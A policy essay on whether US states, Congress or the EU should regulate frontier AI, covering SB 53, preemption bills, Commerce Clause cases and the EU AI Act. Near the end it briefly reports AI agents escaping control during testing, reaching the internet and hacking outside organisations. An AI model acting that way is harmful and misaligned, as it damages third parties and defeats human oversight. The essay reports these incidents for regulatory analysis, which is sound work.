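Eleven days before Newsom signed SB 53, Kevin Frazier told a subcommittee of the House of Representatives that states should not regulate the development of frontier models. *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (Frazier, 2025) argues that threats such as AI-assisted bioweapons concern the whole nation, so only the federal government should address them. Frazier rejects the argument that states may step in because Congress has failed to act.

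His main complaint is that one state's rules on training would govern everyone. Training a model can take months and a huge amount of computing power, so a lab can't do "50 different training runs". It would change its one model to satisfy California. People in Texas would then get that model, perhaps later or with fewer abilities, without having voted for California's legislators. Andreessen Horowitz makes much the same argument.

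Frazier is right about how companies train models, and the objection would be strong against a state rule that dictated training methods. It is much weaker against SB 53, because a company can publish a framework, report an accident or protect a whistleblower without changing its model. Frazier would let states specify disclosure duties "in particular contexts" and police deceptive practices. He doesn't say whether those contexts include model development, but disclosures about it don't require a second training run.

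SB 53 could still affect models indirectly. A company must follow its own framework, so if it has promised more testing than it has done, it may have to delay a release for everyone. A company that has to describe its tests in public may also decide to improve them. But the company chose the promise and can revise it, and customers in Texas already had reason to expect the company to keep its word before California required it to.

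Even if states regulated training, a company would not usually need a separate model for each state. If one state required two weeks of safety testing and another required four, four weeks would satisfy both. Separate models would be necessary only if the rules contradicted each other, for instance if one state required companies to make their models refuse certain questions about viruses and another required them to make their models answer. The more likely problem is that the strictest state sets the rule for everyone. Its rule may be too strict for the country as a whole, especially if that state bears little of the cost.

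Frazier counts the harms to people outside California, such as slower progress in health care and education, but leaves out the benefits to them. If a rule prevents a pandemic, Texans gain about as much per person as Californians do. If outsiders' share of the harms is similar to their share of the benefits, the mismatch disappears.

This doesn't answer his point about consent. A Texan who would accept the extra risk to get the better model sooner has no say in California's law. On the self-government reading of subsidiarity, that is a loss even if the rule is good. However, the Texan also has no vote in a company's decision to release a risky model, and does have representatives in Congress, which can override California. Several bills in Congress would do so.

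The objection becomes much stronger against the November recommendations, which propose a power to shut down a dangerous model. If California's order applied only to users in the state, it would do little to stop someone in Nevada from using the model to start a pandemic. If it applied everywhere, one state would be switching off a product that people around the world rely on. Most of them would probably be grateful in a real emergency, but if the state was mistaken, about 96% of the loss would fall on people outside California, assuming that the model's value is distributed in line with economic output.

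### The limit on burdening interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer that a state may not burden that commerce too heavily even where Congress has passed no law, a principle known as the dormant Commerce Clause. They nearly always strike down laws that favour a state's own businesses over outsiders. SB 53 is fairly safe from challenge on that ground because it treats all frontier developers alike and many of those it covers are Californian.

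Laws that treat in-state and out-of-state businesses alike face an easier test from Pike v. Bruce Church (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state, which would have required a new packing plant costing about $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled against Arizona and held that an even-handed law is valid unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

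The word "local" makes Pike balancing very different from a comparison of total costs and benefits. Suppose a safety rule costs $100 million, almost all of it outside California, and brings $3 billion in benefits worldwide. California's 0.5% share of those benefits is $15 million. A court that counted only local benefits would find that the burden was more than six times the benefits, although the rule's total benefits are thirty times its cost. Pike balancing guards against states exporting costs, but it could also stop a state from protecting people elsewhere.

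National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023) made such challenges harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs bred in very small pens, and nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The justices unanimously rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it has practical effects in other states. They also rejected the producers' Pike claim by five votes to four, but the majority disagreed about why. Some thought judges can't weigh money against a moral objection to cruelty, and some thought the producers hadn't alleged a large enough burden. Six justices still supported Pike balancing.

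Frazier argues that Ross doesn't protect state rules on AI development, because "a pig is a pig" wherever it is raised, while a model trained under one state's rules differs from a model trained under another's. The contrast is less sharp than he suggests. The pork producers lost in Ross even though they had also argued that they couldn't confine the change to California, since the cuts from a single pig may go to many states.

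The producers came close to winning, though. Five justices thought they had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, but one of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, voted against them because she thought a court couldn't compare that burden with the law's moral benefits. An AI safety law protects lives and property, which she might find easier to weigh. A company that had to retrain its model for one state would therefore have a serious case. The case against having to publish a framework would be poor, because the burden is small and the company wouldn't need to change its product in other states.

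Nobody appears to have challenged SB 53 in court, but Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 over a different California law, which requires AI companies to disclose information about their training data. xAI called that law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A disclosure may cost little to write but could contain information worth a great deal to a competitor. SB 53 reduces this problem by letting companies remove trade secrets from what they publish, provided they explain the omission and keep the full version for five years.

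## Congress and the override of state AI laws

The dormant Commerce Clause matters only while Congress has not legislated on the issue. Congress can override (preempt) state AI laws, or expressly permit ones that courts might otherwise strike down. Its members have proposed several ways to divide AI oversight between the federal government and the states, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026, so SB 53 remained in force.

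A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling forbids stricter state rules. Most of the ceilings proposed for AI would bar states from regulating certain subjects at all, leaving only the federal rule. Congress could also forbid state rules without writing a federal rule to replace them.

### What floors and ceilings correct

Suppose again that making a company spend $s million on testing prevents harm worth $20√s million, so the efficient amount is $100 million. A lax state, whose benefit share is half its cost share, requires $25 million. A strict state, whose benefit share is twice its cost share, requires $400 million. Each state regulates a different company. The table shows the net gain to everyone, in millions of dollars, under different federal laws.

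| Federal law | Company in the lax state | Company in the strict state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 0 |
| Floor of $100 million | 100 | 0 |
| Ceiling of $100 million | 75 | 100 |
| Single national rule of $100 million | 100 | 100 |
| Ban on state rules, with no federal rule | 0 | 0 |

A federal floor helps where states protect too little, and a federal ceiling helps where they push costs onto outsiders. The ban loses the lax state's $75 million and gains nothing in the strict state. It would do better than leaving the choice to states only where a state's share of the benefits was more than twice its share of the costs. If the state's share of the benefits were three times its share of the costs, it would require $900 million of testing to prevent $600 million of harm. California could be in that position if outsiders paid almost all the costs of its rules.

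The single national rule does best partly because, in the example, Congress knows the right amount. If Congress mistakenly chose $25 million, no state could correct it. Each state in the example also has its own company. But a developer that sells one model nationwide has to satisfy the strictest state, so a floor affects that developer only if it is stricter than every state's rule.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote two of the main proposals, both with ceilings. They argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". This is true of catastrophic risks, but it mainly supports a floor, because a state tends to regulate too little when most of the people its rules protect live elsewhere. The case for a ceiling requires that the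 costs of a state's rules cross state lines more than the benefits do.

### Problems that states cannot solve separately

Article I, Section 8 of the Constitution lists the powers of Congress, such as taxing, raising armies and regulating commerce among the states. The legal scholars Robert Cooter and Neil Siegel argue in *Collective Action Federalism* (2010) that these powers are all meant to let Congress solve problems that states can't solve separately. Before 1787, states often failed to pay their share of national expenses, and some put up barriers to their neighbours' trade. The Constitutional Convention resolved that Congress should be able to legislate where the states were "separately incompetent". Cooter and Siegel read the final list of powers as a more specific version of that resolution.

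On this theory, Congress has a strong claim to regulate catastrophic risk from AI. Every state would benefit from safer models, but each would rather another state bear the cost of policing developers. Cost exporting, like the old trade barriers, is also a problem that its victims can't solve alone. Congress has less reason to take over a rule that makes employers in Denver review rejected job applications, since Colorado can manage that itself.

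Aziz Huq criticised this approach in *Does the Logic of Collective Action Explain Federalism Doctrine?* (2014). He argued that states face many kinds of shared problem and can solve some of them through bargaining or imitation. The national government also has collective action problems, so a task moved to Washington may fail there too. Huq therefore doubts that courts can use the theory to decide where federal power should end.

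The record of AI legislation gives some support to both sides. California, New York and Illinois adopted closely matching laws without Congress, while Congress spent a year and a half on proposals without passing any. But the state laws impose cheap disclosure rules, and an expensive rule would give each state more reason to leave regulation to the others. Huq's criticism is most damaging to Cooter and Siegel's theory if judges use the theory as a legal test. Few people doubt that Congress may regulate a product that companies sell in every state, but the theory doesn't settle whether Congress should also stop the states from regulating it.

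### How Congress treated earlier technologies

Fu and Phillips-Robins find that when Congress has overridden state laws on new technologies, it has mostly done so to keep a national industry from facing conflicting rules, to restrain a state whose rules would govern everyone, or to use federal expertise.

In 1958, after fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft flying under separate rules, Congress created a federal agency to control the airspace under uniform rules. In 1978 it reduced federal regulation of airlines and barred states from regulating their rates, routes and services. The 1978 law is a precedent for blocking state rules without replacing them all, but competition between airlines could protect passengers from high fares. Competition between AI companies doesn't protect the potential victims of an AI-assisted pandemic, who may never have used an AI model.

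California set the first limits on vehicle emissions in the early 1960s. Carmakers at first argued that other states didn't need them, and asked for national standards only when New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own limits. In 1967 Congress overrode state standards but let California apply for permission to keep stricter ones. Other states later gained the right to copy California's standards, but not to write their own.

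Carmakers could comply with two standards by building two versions of a car. A similar exception for state rules on AI training would probably make California's standard the national rule, though an exception for disclosure rules would cause fewer problems.

In the late 1980s, many states considered adopting their own nutrition labels, and food companies asked Congress for a single standard. State leaders feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. Congress compromised by setting tough rules that states could enforce but not change.

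A later dispute over genetically modified food shows how fast Congress can move against an outlier. Vermont's law requiring labels had been in effect for less than a month when President Obama signed a much weaker national law that replaced it. About half the states had similar proposals pending, and most experts thought the foods posed no additional risk. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that Congress should override an outlier state only if its rule is also bad and likely to spread.

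Nuclear power is the best precedent for federal control based on expertise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial plant, which few states could match. But states have important powers too. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that California could refuse new plants for economic reasons, and in 1984 that a worker's family could seek punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination. National safety standards therefore don't require national control of planning or compensation. Fu and Phillips-Robins warn that a single regulator can become a bottleneck, a complaint critics often make about the commission.

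Fu and Phillips-Robins think the strongest case for federal AI rules is in model development. Developers sell much the same model everywhere, spend enormous sums before the first sale and can serve each extra customer fairly cheaply. The federal government also knows more than any state about biological weapons and other national security threats. But in September 2025 they saw no urgent need for a broad override, because no conflicting state laws on development had appeared. The three states' laws later converged, which supports their view. California's November recommendations are a better candidate for an outlier, but it is much less clear that those rules would be bad than it was for Vermont's labels.

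### Where the proposals draw the line

The proposals since 2025 differ in how much oversight they would move to the federal government and in how far they would let states go beyond federal rules.

| Proposal | Jobs that would move to Washington | Limit on states |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | A ban on enforcing most AI laws |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly | Lawsuits and pressure over funding, with a request for a law overriding state rules |
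| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Standards, testing, incident reports and supervision of private assessors | A ceiling on model development rules for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Standards, incident reports, supervision of private assessors and emergency orders | A ceiling on rules about disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models | An override of state laws |
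| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Standards, incident reports, outside checks and emergency orders | A floor |

### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, and two senators negotiated a version lasting five years. Their compromise collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

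Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that Congress doesn't usually override state laws without a federal replacement, and that working out the replacement helps show which state laws to override. A moratorium on state AI laws with no replacement may also be unconstitutional. The Supreme Court ruled in Murphy v. NCAA (2018) that Congress can't order state legislatures not to pass laws and must regulate private parties instead. Supporters of a moratorium could reply that it gives companies a right to be free of state AI rules, which is how the Court explained the 1978 airline deregulation law.

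The vote affected catastrophic risk policy almost at once. The Carnegie Endowment reported later in July that Scott Wiener had proposed expanding SB 53 to cover transparency at frontier companies. If the moratorium had passed, California probably couldn't have enforced the resulting law, and no federal law would have served the same purpose.

President Trump signed his executive order on 11 December 2025. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and states with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 act, and four months later the Justice Department went to court to oppose it.

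Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law that would override conflicting state AI laws but spare rules on child safety, most rules on data centres, and states' own purchase and use of AI. The exemptions for data centres and state purchasing fit the theory well. If Ohio buys software for its own offices, Ohioans pay most of the cost of any restrictions and get most of the benefit. By the same reasoning, many state rules on hiring and housing decisions would be spared too, but the order didn't exempt those by name.

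### The draft of June 2026

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft in June, a few weeks after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315. Fu and Phillips-Robins expect Congress to act at about this point, after state laws have begun to multiply but before they become entrenched.

*The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bar states from regulating the "development" of any AI model for three years. Development covers what a developer does before release, including training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough. States could still regulate anything that happens on or after release, and general laws and common-law claims would still apply. This division resembles the one between model-level and use-level rules, but it depends on timing, so a state could still restrict the model itself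 once it is released.

Trahan's office explains in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would turn the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws into national ones. It would also override the California law that requires developers to summarise their training data, which xAI challenged in court. That law covers developers of every size, but the federal duties would apply only to frontier companies, so the draft would remove a state rule for smaller developers without replacing it.

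The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would do most of the new federal work. It would test models and license private organisations to assess whether developers had reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre, up from $15 million. The extra money would help the centre pass subsidiarity's added value test.

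Trahan's office compares the draft's enforcement to the Clean Air Act's. State attorneys general could receive confidential reports and sue developers under the federal rules, so that "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". The history of tall chimneys suggests that this safeguard has limits, since states could enforce the federal rules but couldn't fix one that measured the wrong thing.

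The draft's preemption of state laws would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office says this would force Congress to reconsider the subject as the technology changed. But the duty to hire independent assessors would expire on the same day, and developers would have up to a year to comply, so independent assessment could last as little as two years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about advanced AI.

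### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It uses the same computing threshold as SB 53 and a similar definition of catastrophic risk. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, whereas SB 53 lets each company decide what its framework requires.

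Large developers would need annual audits to check whether they follow their frameworks. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a licensed private assessor to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Fines would reach $1 million per day for each violation.

The bill would also improve on SB 53's reporting rules by counting loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. Under that rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face.

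Its emergency power goes well beyond SB 53. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding of imminent risk. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could lead to prison. Other federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only by using this procedure.

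States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports related to catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, so the word "new" apparently does not exempt existing laws. States would keep their general laws, which should allow California's unfair competition and nuisance suit against OpenAI to continue. They could also regulate employers and other users of AI, protect children and control their own purchases.

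*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post on the bill, objects that the FRONTIER Act drops the June draft's protection for whistleblowers. An employee could lose their job for reporting a danger to the Under Secretary. This is a serious omission, but SB 53's whistleblower rules would probably survive because the ceiling doesn't mention retaliation against employees. An employee in a state without similar protection would be worse off than under the June draft.

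### A ceiling on the wrong laws

Disclosure rules are a poor target for a federal ceiling because they usually impose little cost outside the state that adopts them. Yet they are the state rules that the FRONTIER Act most clearly preempts.

Shutdown orders and limits on training could burden other states far more, but the FRONTIER Act's ceiling doesn't clearly cover either. A California law forbidding companies to let a model design its successor, for example, would not regulate disclosure, audits or incident reports. The bill blocks state rules that require developers to obtain approval before release, and a court might find that a state shutdown power conflicted with the federal emergency power. But as worded, the bill could stop California from requiring a safety report while still letting it prohibit the training described in that report. The June draft would have blocked the limit on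 training, though probably not the shutdown of a model already on sale.

The ceiling would also protect every AI developer from state rules on these subjects, while only large developers would have to publish a framework under the federal bill. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI development over three years would count as large under SB 53 if it had trained a frontier model, but not under the FRONTIER Act. No government could then make it publish a framework on catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, even if improved methods allowed smaller companies to build dangerous models with less computing power.

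Timing would create another gap. Large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, but the ceiling would apply from enactment because the bill sets no delay for it. Companies could spend months under neither SB 53's framework duty nor the federal one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that overriding state laws is quick, but testing methods and qualified assessors take years to develop. Congress could avoid the gap by letting each state rule lapse only when its federal replacement took effect.

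### Conditions for accepting a ceiling

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, is willing to discuss a federal framework but wants more in return than the FRONTIER Act offers. It objects that the ceiling has no end date. Repealing the ceiling would require both chambers and usually the president to agree. With an end date, states would regain their powers unless the ceiling's supporters won a vote in Congress to extend it.

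The group also objects to letting developers decide whether to release a dangerous model. Under the bill, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Even an honest developer could pass this test while skipping a cheap precaution. For example, a model with expected benefits of $10 billion and an expected catastrophic loss of $8 billion would pass, even if another $100 million of testing might halve that loss. A better test would be whether each further precaution was worth its cost.

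*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats independent checks of individual systems and of a developer's general safety practices as a condition of any serious federal framework. The group wants the government to do these checks at first because no adequate private market exists yet. Private firms could gradually take over if the government approved them and kept its own power to act. The FRONTIER Act instead relies on private assessors from the start, but it also orders an annual study of whether there are enough of them and whether they are independent of the industry.

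The bill would protect licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless victims could prove wilful misconduct. This might persuade more firms to become assessors, but it would also give them less reason to be careful. The threat of losing their licence would have to provide much of the deterrence that lawsuits otherwise would.

### Leaving the states free to act

The legal scholar David Rubenstein defends state AI laws as a way to try different approaches while the technology is still changing. Dividing authority also limits the damage if the federal government chooses badly or fails to act. SB 53 supports this argument, since the federal bills borrow heavily from it and later legislators could correct its failure to cover near misses.

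The argument works better for rules that can differ from state to state. If Colorado requires human review of hiring decisions and Utah doesn't, researchers can compare the results, but they can't compare two training rules if the same model is sold in both states. Even then, a second state can notice something the first missed, as Illinois did when it added audits.

OpenAI has promoted what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt matching laws that can become the basis for a national standard. Matching laws would spare companies from conflicting rules even before Congress acts.

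Matching laws don't solve the problem of states protecting too little, since the laws may all be weak. A company that supports uniformity also has a reason to prefer a weak common rule. But OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which suggests that companies don't always want the weakest rule. States also can't guarantee that their laws will continue to match, because any legislature can amend its own law and a binding agreement between states may need the consent of Congress.

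### The proposals of autumn 2026

By September, senators were discussing stronger federal powers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators wanted AI companies to owe a duty of care, meaning they must take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The law would also let the government block the release of unsafe models, and it would override state AI laws. An override is easier to accept when the federal rule is strong, because people lose less protection. But as downwind states discovered with air pollution, a federal power protects nobody if officials never use it, and the same would be true of a power to block models.

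The SAFE AI Act would let states go further than its own requirements. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of it on 19 November. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, the act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, and would include fines, outside checks and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. In November, Trahan also proposed revisions to the FRONTIER Act that would keep stronger state laws.

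Neither proposal was close to becoming law in early December. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were still seeking advice on its text. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, though members can reintroduce it in the new Congress.

The move towards a floor fits the state laws in force so far, which are inexpensive and show little sign of imposing large costs on other states. It fits California's November recommendations less well. A floor would let one state shut down a model or restrict its training for everyone, and if it expressly permitted stricter laws, it could also weaken other states' objections under the dormant Commerce Clause. Congress could instead set a floor for disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection, which would let states ask developers for more information than Washington does. It could reserve any order that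 changes or withdraws a model nationwide for the federal government, which represents all the states affected.

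## The EU AI Act and its split between Brussels and the member states

In 2024 the European Union passed a single set of AI rules for its whole market, the kind of law Congress is still debating. The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) bans a few uses of AI and sets conditions for "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants. It also gives separate duties to companies that develop general-purpose models. The EU's treaties make subsidiarity a legal requirement, so the EU has to explain why its member states couldn't manage alone, whereas Congress can override state laws on interstate commerce without such an explanation.

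### Subsidiarity as a legal requirement

Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union applies the tests of necessity and added value wherever the EU shares power with its member states. The European Parliament lists the internal market, the environment and consumer protection among these fields. National governments may legislate in them only to the extent that the EU has not, so an EU law can displace national laws much as a federal law displaces state ones. The treaty's wording settles little by itself because, as Breton and colleagues note, phrases such as "the scale or effects of the proposed action" allow many interpretations.

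Under Protocol 2 to the treaties, national parliaments have eight weeks to object to a proposal. Each parliament has two votes, and in a two-chamber parliament each chamber has one. Under the "yellow card" procedure, the European Commission must review its proposal if objections reach a third of all votes, but it can keep the text if it gives reasons. Under the "orange card" procedure, if objections reach a majority and the Commission keeps its proposal, either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can reject it on subsidiarity grounds.

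National parliaments have issued three yellow cards and no orange ones, and none of the three was against the AI Act. The Commission withdrew one of the three proposals, a 2012 one on workers' collective action, but denied that it had breached subsidiarity. It kept the other two, which were for a European public prosecutor and for new rules on workers whose employers send them abroad.

The parliaments of the 27 member countries have 54 votes in total, and a yellow card needs 18 within eight weeks. Studying a long bill takes a parliament's time, and its objection forces a review only if enough others object too. Parliaments therefore have a collective action problem of their own when they try to resist centralisation.

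The Court of Justice can annul an EU law for breaching subsidiarity, but according to a 2021 European Parliament working paper, it had never done so. The Court asks only whether a detailed statement gave lawmakers grounds to believe that the EU could achieve the objective better than the member states, which leaves most of the judgment to the institutions that want to act.

A French case could make the review stricter. In August 2024, 60 members of the National Assembly brought the first such challenge by a national parliament, against a regulation that can relocate asylum seekers between member countries. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-553/24* (2026) summarises the advice of Tamara Ćapeta, whose proposed rulings don't bind the judges. She recommended rejecting the challenge, but also argued that harmonising national laws should be a means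 to a separate goal, and that the Court should expect reasons specific to each law instead of stock wording.

Her approach would still favour the EU in one respect. According to Courthouse News, her approach compares EU action with countries acting alone, and leaves out groups of governments cooperating outside the EU. Governments can often do together what none can do separately, so many EU laws will pass that test easily.

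### A single market or a cross-border harm

The AI Act justifies action at EU level in one sentence of its preamble, *Recital 176* in the European Commission's edition. The sentence lists the Act's aims, starting with improving "the functioning of the internal market", followed by promoting trustworthy AI and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. It then says that member states can't sufficiently achieve these aims and that the EU can do better, but it gives no reasons and doesn't mention harm that crosses borders.

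This choice of objective decides the necessity test in advance, as it did with the single market in hiring software that Ohio couldn't create. Lawmakers chose this objective partly for legal reasons. The treaties give the EU no general power over technological risk, so it based the Act mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to align national laws for the sake of the internal market. Lawmakers therefore had to describe their aim in market terms, even if they cared more about safety.

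The Commission's impact assessment for its 2021 proposal gives fuller reasons. Companies can sell products containing AI throughout the EU, so different national rules would raise costs, especially for small firms. The assessment also predicts a race to the bottom, in which developers move to the country with the lightest rules and serve the whole EU from there.

That second reason does describe a spillover, although one that the single market creates. If Denmark had to admit any hiring program that was legal in Malta, Danish applicants would bear some of the harm from Malta's lax rules. An EU standard would then correct that problem.

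There was little evidence that the EU needed to act urgently. Member countries had not yet passed conflicting laws, and the national measures listed in the assessment were mostly voluntary schemes and proposals, such as a prototype Danish data ethics seal and a certification system in Malta. All member countries supported a coordinated European approach, but by acting so early, the EU gave up the chance to compare different national rules.

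The case for EU action is much stronger for frontier models, which the impact assessment did not cover. The 2021 proposal included no duties for developers of general-purpose models. Lawmakers added these duties during the negotiations, as systems like ChatGPT spread.

A simple example can supply the missing argument. Suppose a regulator could spend €20 million a year examining frontier models and prevent €1 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over the world's population. Malta's share of the benefit would be about €70,000 and Germany's about €10 million, so neither would pay for the work alone. The EU, with about 5.4% of the world's people, would gain about €54 million, which is enough to justify the spending. This argument depends on how widely the harm spreads and how much the expertise costs, so it would hold even without a single market. It is the kind of specific reason that Ćapeta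 wants the Court to demand.

### Who supervises what

The AI Act divides enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The table shows the division after amendments that took effect in summer 2026.

| Subject | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including frontier models | AI Office |
| Systems from a company that also developed the underlying model | AI Office, with the exceptions below |
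| AI in the largest online platforms and search engines | AI Office |
| Most systems that use another company's model | National authorities |
| Employers and others that use a system they didn't supply | National authorities |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices, in critical infrastructure or in the courts, and systems that police, border agencies or financial institutions provide | National authorities, even if one company built both system and model |
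| AI that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor |

This roughly matches the split between model-level and use-level rules. Suppose an employer in Lyon ranks job applicants with a program from a small Polish company that uses OpenAI's model. National authorities would supervise both the employer and the Polish company. If OpenAI sold the employer a similar program of its own, the same applicants could be unfairly rejected in the same way, but the AI Office would supervise OpenAI and French authorities would supervise only the employer.

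Economies of scale, rather than spillovers, can explain the difference. The AI Office already has to understand OpenAI's model, so it can investigate OpenAI's hiring software with less work than an authority starting from nothing. The disadvantage is that a complaint from Lyon then competes for attention with complaints from 26 other countries.

The Act divides enforcement between Brussels and the member states more than it divides rule-making. For the systems it covers, it mostly prevents countries from adding their own restrictions. One exception lets them set stricter protections for workers when employers use AI. Oates's argument would support more exceptions of this kind, since a French rule on how employers in France use software has little effect on Poland.

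### What the Digital Omnibus moved to Brussels

The Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The package became the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives 2 August as the start date for the AI Office's wider jurisdiction.

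The Commission already had sole power over general-purpose models. The original Act, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, also had the AI Office supervise a system if the same provider supplied both the system and its model. The Omnibus made this jurisdiction exclusive and widened it to include providers in the same corporate group, so a developer can't change its regulator by selling an app through a subsidiary. It also extended the jurisdiction to AI in the largest platforms and search engines, whose other risks the Commission already regulates.

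For these systems, the AI Office can now inspect companies' premises, order companies to explain how their AI works, impose fines and make a company's promises legally binding. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the office to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will. Providers of high-risk systems that the office supervises must report serious incidents to it, and the office passes the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based.

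The Omnibus also postponed the rules for many high-risk uses, including hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products will apply from August 2028. The European Parliament and Council blame late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Member states will therefore have much less to enforce until these rules apply, although the Act's bans are already in force.

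The European Parliament and Council justified the AI Office's wider role by the need for coherence and by the "reach and impacts" of the systems. They did not cite delays among national authorities, which might have been an argument for centralising. In the regulation's 47 recitals, they also never considered whether national authorities could have done the work, or whether closer cooperation between them would have been enough. Their case for moving the work to the EU level is therefore weak, even if the move was sensible.

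The AI Office must also pass the added value test in practice. Before its enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on safety*. The Omnibus promises the office adequate resources but commits no money, leaving the amount to the ordinary EU budget process.

### Powers over frontier developers

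The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among these risks. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reports that most leading Western developers signed a voluntary code on how to comply but Meta did not, though Meta still has to obey the Act.

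These duties began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. In the meantime, it depended on companies' goodwill. OpenAI offered access to a new model, but Anthropic was slower to share its Mythos model and declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament because the invitation reportedly came at short notice (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Anthropic agreed to give the EU access in June 2026, after months of requests, The Next Web reports.

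Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to demand information and evaluate models itself. It has issued rules on how developers must give it access, which can include access to source code. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times the largest fine for a single violation of SB 53.

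### The investigations and the research exemption

The Commission's first big case came from the attack on Hugging Face and a similar incident at Anthropic, whose model reached the internet during testing and broke into three organisations. On 31 July, Commission officials said they were talking to OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's first requests to frontier developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

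On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

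The main legal dispute is whether the Act applies to the two incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption covers them. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that wording seems to refer to planned trials, and neither company had planned to test its model on the victims.

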